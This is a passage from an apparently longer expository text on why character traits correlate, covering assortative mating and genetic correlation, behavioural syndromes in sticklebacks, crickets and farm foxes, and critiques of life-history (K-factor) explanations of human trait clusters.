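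Future partners already resembled each other in mental health. The median correlation was almost the same whether the partners had the same disorder (0.14) or different ones (0.13). For physical conditions, such as asthma and fractures, the medians were 0.04 and 0.01. In established couples, the median for the same mental disorder was much higher, at 0.25, but the median for different disorders was only 0.16. Studies of established couples, such as the British and Danish ones, therefore probably overstate cross-trait matching slightly. A Finnish register study, *Assortative Mating Across the Full Spectrum of Mental Disorders*, likewise found that correlations between different disorders were just slightly weaker when it counted only diagnoses made at least five years before the couple moved in together.

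People are unlikely to choose partners by diagnosis. Torvik and colleagues tested this with siblings-in-law. If people matched on depression itself, the correlation between someone and their partner's sibling should be the product of the correlation between partners (0.16) and the correlation between siblings (0.23), or about 0.04. The observed correlation was 0.07. Partners seem to match on something that underlies the diagnosis, or to meet through social circles where people are already similar in it. Education is part of the explanation, since holding it constant reduced the correlation between different disorders from 0.13 to 0.07.

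Torvik and colleagues suggest that people match on overall mental health, and that this can contribute to the p factor in the next generation. If partners resemble each other more closely in some hidden trait than in their diagnoses, simulations based on diagnoses could underestimate the genetic effects of this matching.

### Testing the explanation within families

Children inherit different chromosomes independently, so a study that accounts for the parents' genes can measure a variant's effect without including the effects of variants on other chromosomes that mating has associated with it. If mating inflates genetic correlations, those correlations should be smaller in such a study.

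Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, carried out this test with data from 16 groups of people of European ancestry. When a parent's DNA was missing, they inferred it from the DNA of available relatives. They compared ordinary and family-based genetic correlations for 435 pairs of traits and found that ordinary methods had overestimated pleiotropy for 22 of them. For example, the genetic correlation between years of education and body mass index was −0.29 with ordinary methods but −0.07 with family-based ones, which is not clearly different from zero.

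The correlation barely changed for many other pairs. Only 22 of the 435 pairs showed a difference, but family-based estimates are much less precise, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

Partner correlations explained 41 per cent of the variation in ordinary genetic correlations but only 15 per cent in the family-based ones. This drop is evidence that cross-trait mating had inflated the ordinary estimates. Cross-trait mating may not be the only cause of the drop, because family comparisons also remove other distortions, such as the effect parents' genes can have on their children's home through the parents' own education. Some association should remain within families, since matching on one trait makes partners correlate on any other trait that shares its genes.

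*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar declines in newer Norwegian data. When the analysis included the parents' genes, the genetic correlation between depressive symptoms at age eight and depression fell from 0.40 to 0.15. The margins of error overlap, so chance may account for some of the fall. The correlation between school achievement and body mass index weakened from −0.16 to −0.07.

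Bilghese and colleagues looked for traces of past mating in people's genomes and found a smaller effect. Under random mating, a person's variants on one chromosome should be unrelated to those on another, so correlations between chromosomes show how much matching has occurred. They found that mating accounted for at most 8.6 per cent, on average, of the genetic correlations between education and five traits including height, neuroticism and smoking. Border and colleagues had used simulations to estimate about 30 per cent for the same pairs. Part of the gap may be because Bilghese and colleagues measured only the inflation of the true score correlation, while the simulations also included the bias of LD score regression, which nearly doubled the figure in the worked example. Still, the genomes of living people are better evidence than a projection that assumes five generations of constant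 matching.

The most direct test of the p factor is *The structure of psychiatric comorbidity without selection and assortative mating* (Ayorech, Torvik and colleagues, 2024), which used DNA from both parents and a child in 25,293 Norwegian families. The researchers calculated polygenic scores for 11 psychiatric traits. A polygenic score estimates a person's genetic score by adding up their variants, each weighted by its effect in an earlier genome-wide study. The researchers then removed the part of each child's scores that the parents' scores predicted, leaving only the random part of inheritance.

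The same factors appeared with and without this step: a p factor, defined mainly by depression, neuroticism and anxiety, and three narrower factors for neurodevelopmental disorders, psychosis and constraint (anorexia and obsessive–compulsive disorder as opposed to alcohol problems). Ayorech and colleagues conclude that the overlap between disorders is not merely a product of mating.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the weights came from ordinary genome-wide studies of whole populations. In the worked example, such a study gives variants for B a small weight in the score for A, and variants for A a small weight in the score for B. Random inheritance shuffles the variants among siblings but does not correct the weights. Even if the study were very large, polygenic scores for A and B would correlate at 0.22 within families, although the two traits share no genes. Ayorech and colleagues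 acknowledge that the weights may contain bias that their method does not remove. Their result does show that the factor structure doesn't depend on how this generation of parents paired up. Excluding the effect of earlier generations' mate choices would require weights from family-based studies.

Ayorech and colleagues also found that partners' scores on the genetic p factor were practically uncorrelated (0.004), although their scores did correlate on the psychosis factor (0.08) and the constraint factor (0.26). They infer that partner choice is random with respect to general risk, which seems to contradict the register study. But polygenic scores for mental disorders predict very little, so partners' scores should be nearly uncorrelated even if people do match on general mental health. If a score accounts for 2 per cent of the differences in liability to a disorder, and partners correlate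 0.14 on that liability, their scores should correlate only about 0.003 (0.14 × 0.02).

### Character traits and mating

Cross-trait mating probably matters much less for honesty and kindness than for mental disorders. Schwaba and colleagues report that spouses are only slightly similar in personality. Studies of relatives' genomes suggest that this was also true of earlier generations. The main exception among the Big Five is openness, which correlates with education, religiosity and political views, on which couples match strongly. Agreeableness and conscientiousness show little sign of such matching, so mating is unlikely to explain much of their genetic overlap.

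Where spouses do match on different traits, their mating can create a real genetic correlation in a population without any shared mechanism inside the individual. In the worked example, the children's genetic scores for A and B are correlated, so knowing one helps to predict the other. But a treatment that changed A in one of these children would not affect B, because nothing in the child's biology connects them.

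The correlation arises only if people choose partners partly on heritable traits and children inherit from both parents. It persists only if the matching continues over generations. If the children in the example chose partners at random, the covariance between the two scores would halve in the grandchildren, from 0.125 to about 0.06.

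## Sticklebacks, crickets and foxes: linked behaviour without language or culture

Behaviours are correlated in animals too, where language and culture cannot be the reason. Human personality questionnaires rely on trait words, so some of the correlation between honesty and kindness may come from raters' beliefs about which qualities belong together. Gossip about people's characters and schools' attempts to teach several virtues at once may also contribute. None of these influences exists in fish, whose behaviour biologists can measure with a stopwatch. Biologists mostly measure boldness, aggression and activity, so animal studies can show how traits come to be linked, but not whether honesty and kindness should be.

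*Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) defines a behavioural syndrome as a set of behaviours that correlate across individuals over two or more situations. In a population with an aggression syndrome, every animal may become more or less aggressive as the situation changes, but the same animals remain the most aggressive.

Syndromes can be harmful. Streamside salamander larvae that are more active than others when no predators are around are also more active when there are signs of predatory sunfish. Activity helps them grow, but it also makes them more likely to be eaten. Some female fishing spiders attack every male that courts them and so never mate. One hypothesis is that selection favoured voracious young females because food was scarce, and that the voracity carried over into adulthood. If each behaviour could evolve separately, selection should have removed such carryovers,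 so biologists have looked for reasons they persist.

### Two explanations for syndromes

According to the constraint account, the behaviours share a mechanism that is hard to split, such as a gene or a hormone. Sih and colleagues mention a fruit-fly gene that influences foraging in both larvae and adults, as well as behaviour towards parasites. They also describe an experiment in which researchers bred great tits for fast or slow exploration of unfamiliar places. After four generations, the fast explorers were also bold and the slow ones shy, so breeding for one trait had also changed another.

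On the adaptive account, syndromes exist because selection favours certain combinations of behaviours. Suppose bold, aggressive fish and shy, peaceful fish both survive better than fish with the other two combinations. The survivors then tend to carry variants for boldness together with variants for aggression, even if no variant affects both. The resulting genetic correlation, like one produced by cross-trait mating, fades under random mating. It falls by up to half each generation, but more slowly if the genes are close together on a chromosome.

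If a shared mechanism ties boldness to aggression, the two should correlate in every population of a species, and populations that are bolder on average should also be more aggressive. If selection produced the link instead, it should be present in some environments and absent in others.

### Sticklebacks with and without predators

The three-spined stickleback, a small fish, suits this test because it lives in many separate ponds and streams. Dingemanse and colleagues (2007) compared 12 populations, some of which lived with predatory fish. Aggression, activity and exploration formed a syndrome only in ponds with predators. In ponds without them, the behaviours were weakly related or unrelated, as the adaptive account predicts. But fish from the two kinds of pond can differ in experience as well as ancestry, and it is hard to separate these causes by comparing populations.

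Bell and Sih (2007) measured boldness and aggression in the same sticklebacks before and after exposing them to live trout, which ate some of them. The two behaviours were uncorrelated before the exposure and correlated afterwards. The correlation could have arisen because the trout ate fish with certain combinations of traits, or because the surviving fish changed their behaviour. An invented example with 120 fish shows that either process can produce the same correlation.

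| | Bold and aggressive | Bold and peaceful | Shy and aggressive | Shy and peaceful | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trout | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Trout eat 60 fish, and no survivor changes | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |
| No fish dies, but 20 change | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |

We can distinguish the two processes by looking at the survivors' scores from before they met the trout. Those scores would already be correlated if selective death alone produced the correlation, but uncorrelated if it arose only because the fish changed. Both processes seem to have contributed in the real experiment.

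Selective death creates a correlation without changing any individual, and the correlation lasts into the next generation only to the extent that the behaviours are heritable. If the survivors themselves changed, then experience can link two behaviours within one lifetime. Experience can also unlink them. Sih and colleagues noted in 2004 that aggression may correlate with boldness towards predators in inexperienced animals, and that meeting a predator can then break the correlation.

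Syndromes can also appear or disappear as an animal grows up. Smith and Blumstein (2012) cite a study of fishing spiders in which boldness in one context was correlated with boldness in others among adults but not juveniles.

### Do predators usually create syndromes?

Later studies suggest that predation is one influence among several. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* (2026) compared poison frog tadpoles that had and had not been exposed to predators. Among the unexposed tadpoles, those that moved more in a new environment also left a shelter sooner. The exposed tadpoles showed the same pattern, though the evidence was weaker, and the correlations in the two groups did not differ significantly.

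The frog study suggests that evolutionary history may explain the contrast with Bell and Sih's sticklebacks, which came from populations that had not faced strong predation. The tadpoles' ancestors had probably faced it for a long time, since predators occupied about half of the available pools. If selection had already built up a syndrome in these frogs, tadpoles would show it before they met a predator. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

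Wild fish in Brazilian lagoons are harder to fit into this explanation. *Predation risk and abiotic habitat parameters affect personality traits in extremophile populations* examined six populations of a small livebearing fish. Boldness and activity correlated at more than 0.55 in three of them, while two showed no significant correlations between any of the measured behaviours. Neither the level of predation nor any other lagoon feature the researchers measured explained how strongly the behaviours correlated. With only six populations, however, they could have detected only a very strong effect.

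Miller et al. (2016) tested how trout affect the link between behaviour and bony armour in sticklebacks, rather than links between behaviours. They crossed a form that lives near the lake bottom with one that lives in open water, and divided each hybrid family between ponds with and without trout. Several behaviours correlated with armour, but the trout did not strengthen these correlations and had little effect on behaviour.

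Evidence that links between behaviours vary between populations goes beyond the effects of predators. In *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues tested more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage. They measured how much each fish first explored a new place and how its exploration changed over the next few hours. The genetic correlation between initial exploration and later change differed between populations. Ancestry can therefore affect how behaviours are linked, as well as how bold or active the average fish is.

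### Four populations of field crickets

The most thorough genetic comparison supports the constraint account instead. For *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture* (2020), Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann collected about 50 female field crickets from each of four places: Dunnigan in California, Aguila in Arizona, and Socorro and Las Cruces in New Mexico. They bred the crickets in the laboratory and tested 946 descendants over three generations.

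Each cricket took three tests. In the first, the researchers put it in a small artificial burrow and timed how long it took to come out. In the second, they tracked its movements in an empty arena. In the third, it walked on paper soaked in the diluted droppings of leopard geckos, which eat crickets. These crickets usually move more in response to gecko droppings. The tests gave seven measures. Because the researchers knew which crickets were related, they could estimate the genetic correlations between the measures in each population.

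They then tested whether genetic variation had the same shape in all four populations. Each cricket's genetic tendencies can be plotted as a point in a seven-dimensional space, with one dimension per measure. If boldness and activity share genetic influences, the cloud of points is stretched in a direction that combines them. Three such directions accounted for more than 90 per cent of the genetic variation, and the four populations did not differ detectably in them. One of the three was a familiar boldness syndrome, in which active crickets were quicker to leave the burrow and more likely to ignore signs of geckos.

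However, these crickets did not have a single general factor of boldness. Each of the three directions accounted for about a third of the shared genetic variation, and some combined caution in one test with risk-taking in another. For example, a cricket could be cautious about leaving its burrow but take the risk of moving away slowly from the smell of a gecko.

Royauté and colleagues also compared the single direction in which each population varied most. Scores run from 0, when two populations' directions are at right angles, to 1, when they are the same. Dunnigan scored 0.89 with Aguila and 0.77 with Socorro. The other four pairs scored between 0.23 and 0.59, which is within the range that random directions would often produce. Las Cruces matched none of the others well. Its crickets varied along the same three shared directions, but they varied most along a different one.

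Similar selection in all four places could also have produced a shared structure. Royauté and colleagues think this unlikely, because the sites differ in climate and in the number of predators and parasites. If similar selection were the cause, populations close together should also have been the most alike, but Socorro and Las Cruces, in the same state, were a poor match.

If the traits were correlated only because past selection had kept certain variants together, random mating in the laboratory should have halved the average genetic correlation, from 0.36 in the second generation to about 0.18 in the third. The third-generation average was 0.38. The researchers say this result is not conclusive on its own, because they did not repeat the breeding in separate lines. The third generation also had only 163 crickets, and the average was taken over absolute values, so random error alone would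 have kept it above zero.

The shared structure seems to have influenced how the populations evolved. Their average behaviour had diverged mainly along one of the shared directions, with a match of 0.85. Royauté and colleagues say the genetic correlations will keep limiting how the crickets can evolve. They estimate that 47 to 61 per cent of the genetic variation in a behaviour is independent of the other behaviours. Selection on one behaviour would therefore usually change others too, but about half of the genetic variation would still allow a behaviour to change separately.

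An earlier analysis, *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints* (Dochtermann and Dingemanse, 2013), found that genetic correlations between behaviours could restrict evolution more than those between bodily traits do. It could not show whether shared mechanisms or past selection had produced the correlations, which is the question the cricket study was designed to answer.

Within one species, the links can depend on sex. *Activity‐aggression behavioural syndromes exist in males but not in females* (2023) found that more active males of another field cricket species were also more aggressive, but found no such link in females. One suggested reason is that selection does not favour aggression in females. *Sex-specific behavioral syndromes allow the independent evolution of behavioral dimorphism*, by the team behind the four-population study, argues that such differences let male and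 female behaviour evolve independently.

The two accounts can both be partly right. A shared gene may produce one part of a correlation and selection another, as Royauté and colleagues acknowledge. The accounts also explain somewhat different things, one the mechanism inside the animal and the other why that mechanism or combination spread. Selection could even have favoured a gene because it affects two behaviours at once.

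### The farm foxes

In the best-known case, breeding foxes for one behaviour is supposed to have changed many of their other traits. In the late 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred the foxes that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. Within about ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention. Some also had floppy ears, turned-up tails, white patches or longer breeding seasons, although nobody had selected for these traits.

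Charles Darwin had noticed that many domesticated animals share similar traits, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. It is broader than a behavioural syndrome because it includes bodily traits as well as behaviour. Belyaev's result appeared to show that selection for tameness produces the whole set.

In 2014 Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on neural crest cells. These cells form along the back of the early embryo and migrate through the body, where they become pigment cells, parts of the jaws, teeth and ears, and the part of the adrenal glands that releases adrenaline. On this hypothesis, breeding for tameness favours animals with slightly fewer of these cells, or cells that migrate less well. Smaller or less active adrenal glands would make the animals less fearful. The same shortage would leave patches of fur without pigment, weaken the cartilage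 of the ears and shorten the jaws. This is a constraint explanation, because breeders could not easily get tameness without the other traits.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argue that the experiment does not establish the link this hypothesis is meant to explain. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals bred on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where fox farming began in 1887 and breeders selected for unusual coats, including white markings. Decades before Belyaev began, photographs and reports from the island depicted foxes that were friendly to people. Canadian farm foxes also sometimes had white spots or floppy ears.

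Lord and colleagues set three conditions for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. It must appear or quickly become more common when selection for tameness begins, it must be more common in the selected animals than in unselected ones, and the tamer individuals within the selected group must be more likely to have it. They compiled these figures for Belyaev's foxes:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present in Canadian farm foxes? |
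|---|---|---|---|
| White markings | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears were very rare, and hardly more common in the selected foxes than in the unselected ones. White markings and curled tails were much more common in the selected foxes, and the foxes' earlier history in Canada does not explain this difference. A trait can be present before an experiment and still spread during it because genes that affect the trait also affect tameness. But both groups of foxes were small and descended from few founders, so chance could also have made a trait common in one of them. Belyaev and his colleagues also knew which traits they hoped to see, which may have biased their choice of foxes to breed.

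The third condition would test the link more directly, but Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer foxes were more likely to have any of these traits. In rats bred for tameness, genetic mapping found that white spotting and tameness were not inherited together. This is evidence against a shared cause in rats, though it does not rule one out in foxes.

Breeding time may be a better example of a real link, and explaining it does not require neural crest cells. Chronic stress limits reproduction in captive animals, and unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and that foxes which became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Because the second finding concerns change within individual animals, it suggests that fear itself affects when a fox breeds, whereas a spotted fox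 that became more fearful would still have spots.

Evidence from other species is also patchy. Lord and colleagues reviewed seven species, from dogs to mice, and found that many supposed signs of domestication occur only in modern breeds. Domestic cats' skulls, for example, are indistinguishable from those of African wildcats. No species met all three conditions for the traits reported in the foxes.

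In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a 2020 reply to the review, Wright and colleagues accept some of its points about the foxes' origins but object that its conditions are too restrictive and exclude features that nearly all domesticated animals share. Zeder also rejects the evaluation in *Straw Foxes* (2020). The third condition does require data that hardly anyone has collected, so failing it often means only that the link is untested. Still, the foxes are weaker evidence than the popular story suggests. Breeding for tameness clearly made them tamer, but it is not yet known whether it also gave them white patches and curled tails.

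### What linked behaviour requires in animals

As with human traits, a shared gene, hormone or cell type can make two behaviours correlate only if individuals differ in it. Selection can link behaviours without a shared mechanism if animals with some combinations survive or reproduce better than others, but the link reaches the next generation only if the behaviours are heritable. Experience can link behaviours within a single lifetime if it changes them in ways that make them correlate across animals, as exposure to trout seems to have done in some sticklebacks.

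None of these processes needs language or culture, but some of the links they produce last longer than others. If the trout disappeared from a pond, a correlation caused only by selective predation would fade over a few generations of random mating. A correlation caused by a shared hormone could last much longer, even if it no longer benefited the fish.

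## Fast and slow life strategies as an explanation of human trait clusters

Some psychologists think natural selection favoured certain combinations of traits in people, as it may have favoured the combination of boldness and aggression in fish that share ponds with trout. On this account, people who plan ahead, stay with one partner and help others follow a "slow" life strategy, while impulsive, unfaithful and exploitative people follow a "fast" one. The idea comes from life-history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology that studies when organisms mature, how many offspring they have and how long they live. Shared genes and mate choice could in principle link any traits, whereas a life strategy would explain why planning, loyalty and kindness in particular go together.

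### Fast and slow species

An animal has limited energy, and what it uses to reproduce now can't go toward growing, fighting disease or reproducing later. The more offspring it has, the less energy it can put into each. Biologists call the way an organism divides its energy a life-history strategy, though "strategy" here doesn't imply conscious planning.

Rabbits mature quickly, have many young and die early, while elephants mature slowly, have few calves, invest heavily in each and live long. Most mammals fall somewhere between the two on what biologists call the fast-slow continuum. Del Giudice (2020), in *Rethinking the Fast-Slow Continuum of Individual Differences*, reports that this dimension typically accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in mammals' life-history traits, or 30 to 50 per cent after correcting for body size. A second dimension separates species like gazelles,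 whose young are well developed at birth, from species like kangaroos, whose young stay dependent for longer.

Danger to adults is one reason a species might evolve towards the fast end. Suppose an animal can either start breeding this year and have 2 young a year, or keep growing for two more years and then have 4 young a year. If s is its chance of surviving from one year to the next, its expected number of young is

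early breeder: 2 × (1 + s + s² + …) = 2 / (1 − s)

late breeder: 4 × (s² + s³ + …) = 4s² / (1 − s)

| Yearly survival | Early breeder's young | Late breeder's young |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |

Waiting pays only if s² is greater than ½, which means a yearly survival above about 71 per cent.

Danger makes life histories faster only under certain conditions. Lifetime totals are the right comparison only if something keeps the population stable, such as crowding that kills more of the newborn when numbers are high. In a population that grows without limit, a danger that strikes all ages equally makes no difference. If it halves survival at every age, it halves the yearly growth of early-breeding and late-breeding families alike, so whichever was growing faster still is. Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020) point out in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*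 that a danger that mainly kills the young should, if anything, slow life histories down.

### The K-factor in American twins

Biologists used to call fast species r-selected and slow ones K-selected, after two terms in an equation for population growth. In the 1980s some psychologists began to apply the distinction to people. Some early researchers argued, controversially, that human populations had different strategies because they had evolved under different conditions. Researchers soon turned to differences between individuals.

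The best-known measure is the K-factor of Aurelio José Figueredo's group at the University of Arizona. Figueredo, Vasquez and colleagues, in *The Heritability of Life History Strategy* (2004), used a national survey of Americans aged 25 to 74. Their sample contained 642 pairs of twins, about half of them identical, and all the twins were parents. The researchers picked out questions that they agreed should reflect a slow strategy and grouped them into 20 scales. All 20 scales loaded positively on a single factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of their reliable variance. These are some of the loadings:

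| Scale | Loading on the K-factor |
|---|---|
| Altruism towards people outside the family | 0.64 |
| Planning | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 0.60 |
| Support from friends | 0.55 |
| Support from family | 0.51 |
| Quality of marriage or partnership | 0.42 |
| Financial status | 0.42 |
| Religiosity | 0.28 |

Health and well-being formed a second factor, which correlated 0.54 with the K-factor. The Big Five formed a third, defined mostly by extraversion, agreeableness and openness, which correlated 0.69 with the K-factor. The researchers summarised all three in a "Super-K" factor. Adjusting for sex, race, income and education barely changed these results, so the factors do not merely reflect social advantage as measured by those variables.

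The K-factor correlated 0.60 between identical twins and 0.27 between fraternal twins. Doubling the gap, as in the twin method described earlier, gave a heritability of 0.65. For Super-K the correlations were 0.56 and 0.22, and the heritability was 0.68. The estimated effect of growing up in the same home was zero.

These heritabilities are too high, because genetic differences can't explain a larger share of the variation than the correlation between identical twins. The excess could be due to chance, or to genetic variants that have effects only in combination, which would make fraternal twins less than half as similar as identical ones. Figueredo and Rushton reanalysed the same twins in *Evidence for shared genetic dominance between the general factor of personality* and could not rule out such combined effects.

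Still, the study is good evidence that altruism, planning and stable relationships share genetic influences. Figueredo and colleagues went further and concluded that regulatory genes coordinate these traits as parts of one reproductive strategy. But life-history theory is about age at maturity, number of children and lifespan, and none of the 20 scales measures these. The link to reproduction therefore comes from the theory rather than the twin data.

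### Why people need not vary as species do

Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, object that differences between species and differences between individuals have different causes. Humans are taller than rabbits because selection acted differently on their ancestors. But a man may be taller than his brother just because he inherited more of the height-increasing variants their parents carried. The brothers have the same ancestors, so past selection can't explain the difference between them.

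The same applies to combinations of traits. Suppose devoted parenting increases reproductive success in large animals but not in small ones. One species will then accumulate genetic variants for both large size and devoted parenting, while another becomes small and invests little in its young. These combinations last because the two species do not interbreed. Within a single species, random mating breaks them up once selection stops favouring them, as it would in sticklebacks if the trout disappeared. In Zietsch and Sidari's simulations, the correlation between traits was weak even while selection lasted, and it was weaker when more variants influenced each trait. Thousands of variants influence most human traits.

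The pattern within a species can be the reverse of the pattern between species. Mammal species with large litters tend to have short lives, but a well-fed rabbit may have more young than a starving rabbit and also live longer.

Del Giudice, who has long worked on life strategies in people, agrees that researchers can't just assume the two patterns match. He calls the assumption an "ecological gambit", a starting point that may or may not prove useful. His main reason for trying it is that every individual faces the same basic trade-offs that shaped the species. Selection can also link traits more durably through hormones. In vertebrates, for example, testosterone and related hormones regulate how much effort goes into mating, parenting and survival. A genetic variant that alters such a hormone could shift several traits at once, and persistent selection could favour such variants.

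This also answers another of Zietsch and Sidari's objections, that traits influenced by thousands of tiny genetic effects leave no room for regulatory genes, because many small variants can act through one hormone system. Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues (2021) also disputed the critique by reanalyzing data on species and human families. Del Giudice admits, however, that no one has developed his arguments into detailed mathematical models. He shows that people could vary along a fast-slow continuum, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about people.

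### A strategy, or general good condition?

If a slow life strategy involves trade-offs, people who follow it should give something up, for instance by having fewer sexual partners or starting families later. But people who score high on the K-factor don't seem to give up anything the scales measure. They report better marriages, more friends, more money and better health.

Zietsch and Sidari suggest a simpler explanation. Mutations are random changes to a complex design, so those that have any effect tend to do harm, often to several traits at once. People who carry fewer of them would be in somewhat better condition overall. To illustrate this, they calculated genetic correlations between measures of physical and mental health, using UK Biobank data from up to 337,000 people and several other large studies. Most of the correlations were positive, so genetic variants associated with one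 kind of poor health tend to be associated with others. This is hard to explain as a strategy, because being both physically and mentally ill has no obvious advantage.

Del Giudice accepts that harmful mutations matter, but replies that differences in overall condition can hide trade-offs. Zietsch and Sidari themselves give the example of typing. A typist who speeds up makes more mistakes, so speed and accuracy trade off within each person. But faster typists are more accurate on average, because some people are better at typing. Similarly, a healthy, attractive person may have both more partners and a more stable family. Researchers would have to control for overall condition to see the trade-off.

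There is some evidence of such a trade-off. Del Giudice notes that people with a stronger desire for short-term sexual encounters tend to have a weaker desire for stable relationships. *The structure and invariance of human life history indicators* (2020) found a small inverse correlation between competing for mates and the Super-K factor, though the earlier study it followed up had not. Strategy and general condition could both contribute to the K-factor, but we can't tell from a high K score alone how much each contributes.

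### Two theories with one name

Nettle and Frankenhuis argue that psychologists and biologists now mean different things by "life-history theory". In their sample of recent papers that used the term, all 20 psychology papers referred to the fast-slow continuum, compared with 2 of the 20 papers on other species. To biologists, the theory is mostly a way of building mathematical models, which predict different things for different organisms. *The evolution of life-history theory* explains that the continuum came from observed correlations across species rather than from such a model.

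Psychologists have also added many traits that biologists never included, such as religiosity and optimism, partly because those traits correlate with others already on the list. Nettle and Frankenhuis say they are describing the two approaches without judging them, but this practice weakens the explanation. If the theory counts a trait as slow because it correlates with other slow traits, it cannot also explain why they correlate.

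Stearns and Rodrigues (2020), in *On the use of "life history theory" in evolutionary psychology*, object that biologists first detected the fast-slow continuum by comparing broad groups of species, and that its relevance to differences between individuals is unclear. Del Giudice replies that the pattern across species is robust and that biologists have recently revived r/K models in an improved form. But he agrees that psychologists have often treated tentative hypotheses as established theory.

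### Does a dangerous childhood make people fast?

Many psychologists now attribute life strategies mainly to development. They propose that children exposed to signs of danger, such as deaths nearby or a disrupted family, develop faster strategies because they may not live long. *A Double-Track Pathway to Fast Strategy in Humans and Its Personality Correlates* lists several findings that fit this proposal. For example, girls who grow up without a father or with a stepfather tend to start menstruating earlier, and early menstruation predicts earlier pregnancy and more children.

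Genes could produce the same pattern. A woman who matured early may have had children young, with a partner who later left, and her daughter may have inherited her gene variants for early maturity. Zietsch and Sidari report that links between childhood environment and adult traits often weaken or disappear when studies control for genes. They also point out that the shared home had no detectable effect on the K-factor in Figueredo's own twin study.

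Stearns and Rodrigues doubt the theory behind the proposal. Even if danger makes a species evolve faster life histories, children need not respond to danger in the same way. "Harsh" can also have several meanings, including more deaths, slower growth or greater unpredictability, and these can favour different strategies. In many situations, early maturity could plausibly be explained by better nutrition instead, which doesn't suggest a harsh environment.

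People may also simply learn from their surroundings. Gillian Pepper and Daniel Nettle, who defend an evolutionary account of behaviour in poverty, compared that behaviour to children in Hungary learning Hungarian and later driving on the right. Zietsch and Sidari reply that the example supports their own side, because evolution explains why people can learn languages, but explaining why one person speaks Hungarian and another English requires looking at how learning works.

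Del Giudice calls the conflict with the twin studies a major challenge. One possible answer is that some children are much more sensitive to their environment than others, which could hide the effect of the home in them under some conditions. He also cites natural experiments in which children matured earlier after traumatic events such as earthquakes, though these do not show whether milder family stress has the same effect. Early stress may also wear out the body, in which case reproducing early could make sense even if the surroundings become safe, because the person is likely to die sooner.

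Researchers still use the developmental version, for instance in *Life history and child development* (2025). *Harshness Predicts Reproduction in Brazilian Municipalities and US Counties* (April 2026) tests it by comparing places, so it doesn't settle whether individuals who have faced more danger have children earlier. Births could come earlier in more dangerous counties even if the people having children early were not the ones who had faced the most danger.

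### What the scales measure

Neuroticism shows how hard it can be to test the theory. Neurotic people worry a lot and avoid risks, which seems to fit a slow strategy, since fast strategists are supposed to be bold. But neuroticism correlates with low scores on the K-factor, so researchers have classified it as fast and then counted the correlation as support for the theory. Zietsch and Sidari call this circular, and Del Giudice agrees. He wants researchers to check these traits against actual outcomes, such as the number of sexual partners or the age at which people have children.

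Gruijters and Fleuren (2017), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, object that K-factor research confuses what behaviour achieves with the mechanism that produces it. For example, one person may delay having children out of caution and another because of lengthy training. Both follow a slow strategy in the biological sense, but a single inner trait called K need not have caused both delays.

Evidence from animals also offers little support for this explanation. Zietsch and Sidari cite a 2018 meta-analysis led by Raphaël Royauté. Traits that should correlate positively if individual animals vary from fast to slow had an average correlation of only 0.06, and of −0.16 among females. Del Giudice replies that the meta-analysis tested one tentative list of predictions, and that the researchers who proposed the list did not expect it to apply to most species.

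He adds that luck keeps correlations between individuals low. If chance accounts for half of the variation in how long animals live, even a trait that explained all the rest would correlate only √0.5 = 0.71 with lifespan. If the trait explained a quarter of the rest and researchers measured it with 80 per cent reliability, the correlation would be

√(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.32

This is a fair warning against expecting very strong correlations, but it does not explain a negative average among females.

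### Del Giudice's four profiles

Del Giudice's revised model has two slow profiles and two fast ones. The prosocial/caregiving profile resembles the original slow type, and the antagonistic/exploitative profile resembles the original fast type. *Is it good to be bad?* describes a similar view of psychopathy as a fast strategy that puts finding mates ahead of raising children. The other slow profile, skilled/provisioning, is more common in men and goes with autistic-like traits. The other fast profile, creative/seductive, goes with narcissistic and psychotic-like traits.

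In the revised model, Del Giudice lists honesty-humility and conscientiousness among the core markers of a slow strategy but leaves out agreeableness, because people with the skilled/provisioning profile are moderately agreeable at most. Someone can be honest and plan ahead without being especially warm, so this model gives less reason than the K-factor to expect all good traits to rise together. It is also harder to test, because standard factor analysis could not find the four profiles even if they existed.

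### What a life strategy depends on

A life-strategy explanation applies only to organisms that have a finite lifespan and must divide limited energy among growth, survival and reproduction. How they divide it must affect how many descendants they leave, and some of the differences between individuals must be heritable, or selection could not shape the strategy. The developmental version also requires that cues of danger in childhood predict something about adult life, and that an evolved mechanism responds to those cues by changing several traits together. Without a reproductive trade-off, planning and loyalty could still be correlated, but a slow life strategy would not explain the correlation.

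## Choosing partners by character: why consistent goodness might have evolved

A slow life strategy is supposed to bring its benefits through reproduction over a long life. Honesty and kindness might also bring more direct benefits, because people choose whom to cooperate with. A man who keeps his promises only when someone is watching gains a little each time he cheats. But once others find out, they will hunt, trade and share food with somebody else. If reliable people attract the best partners, being good all the time could be more beneficial than being good selectively.

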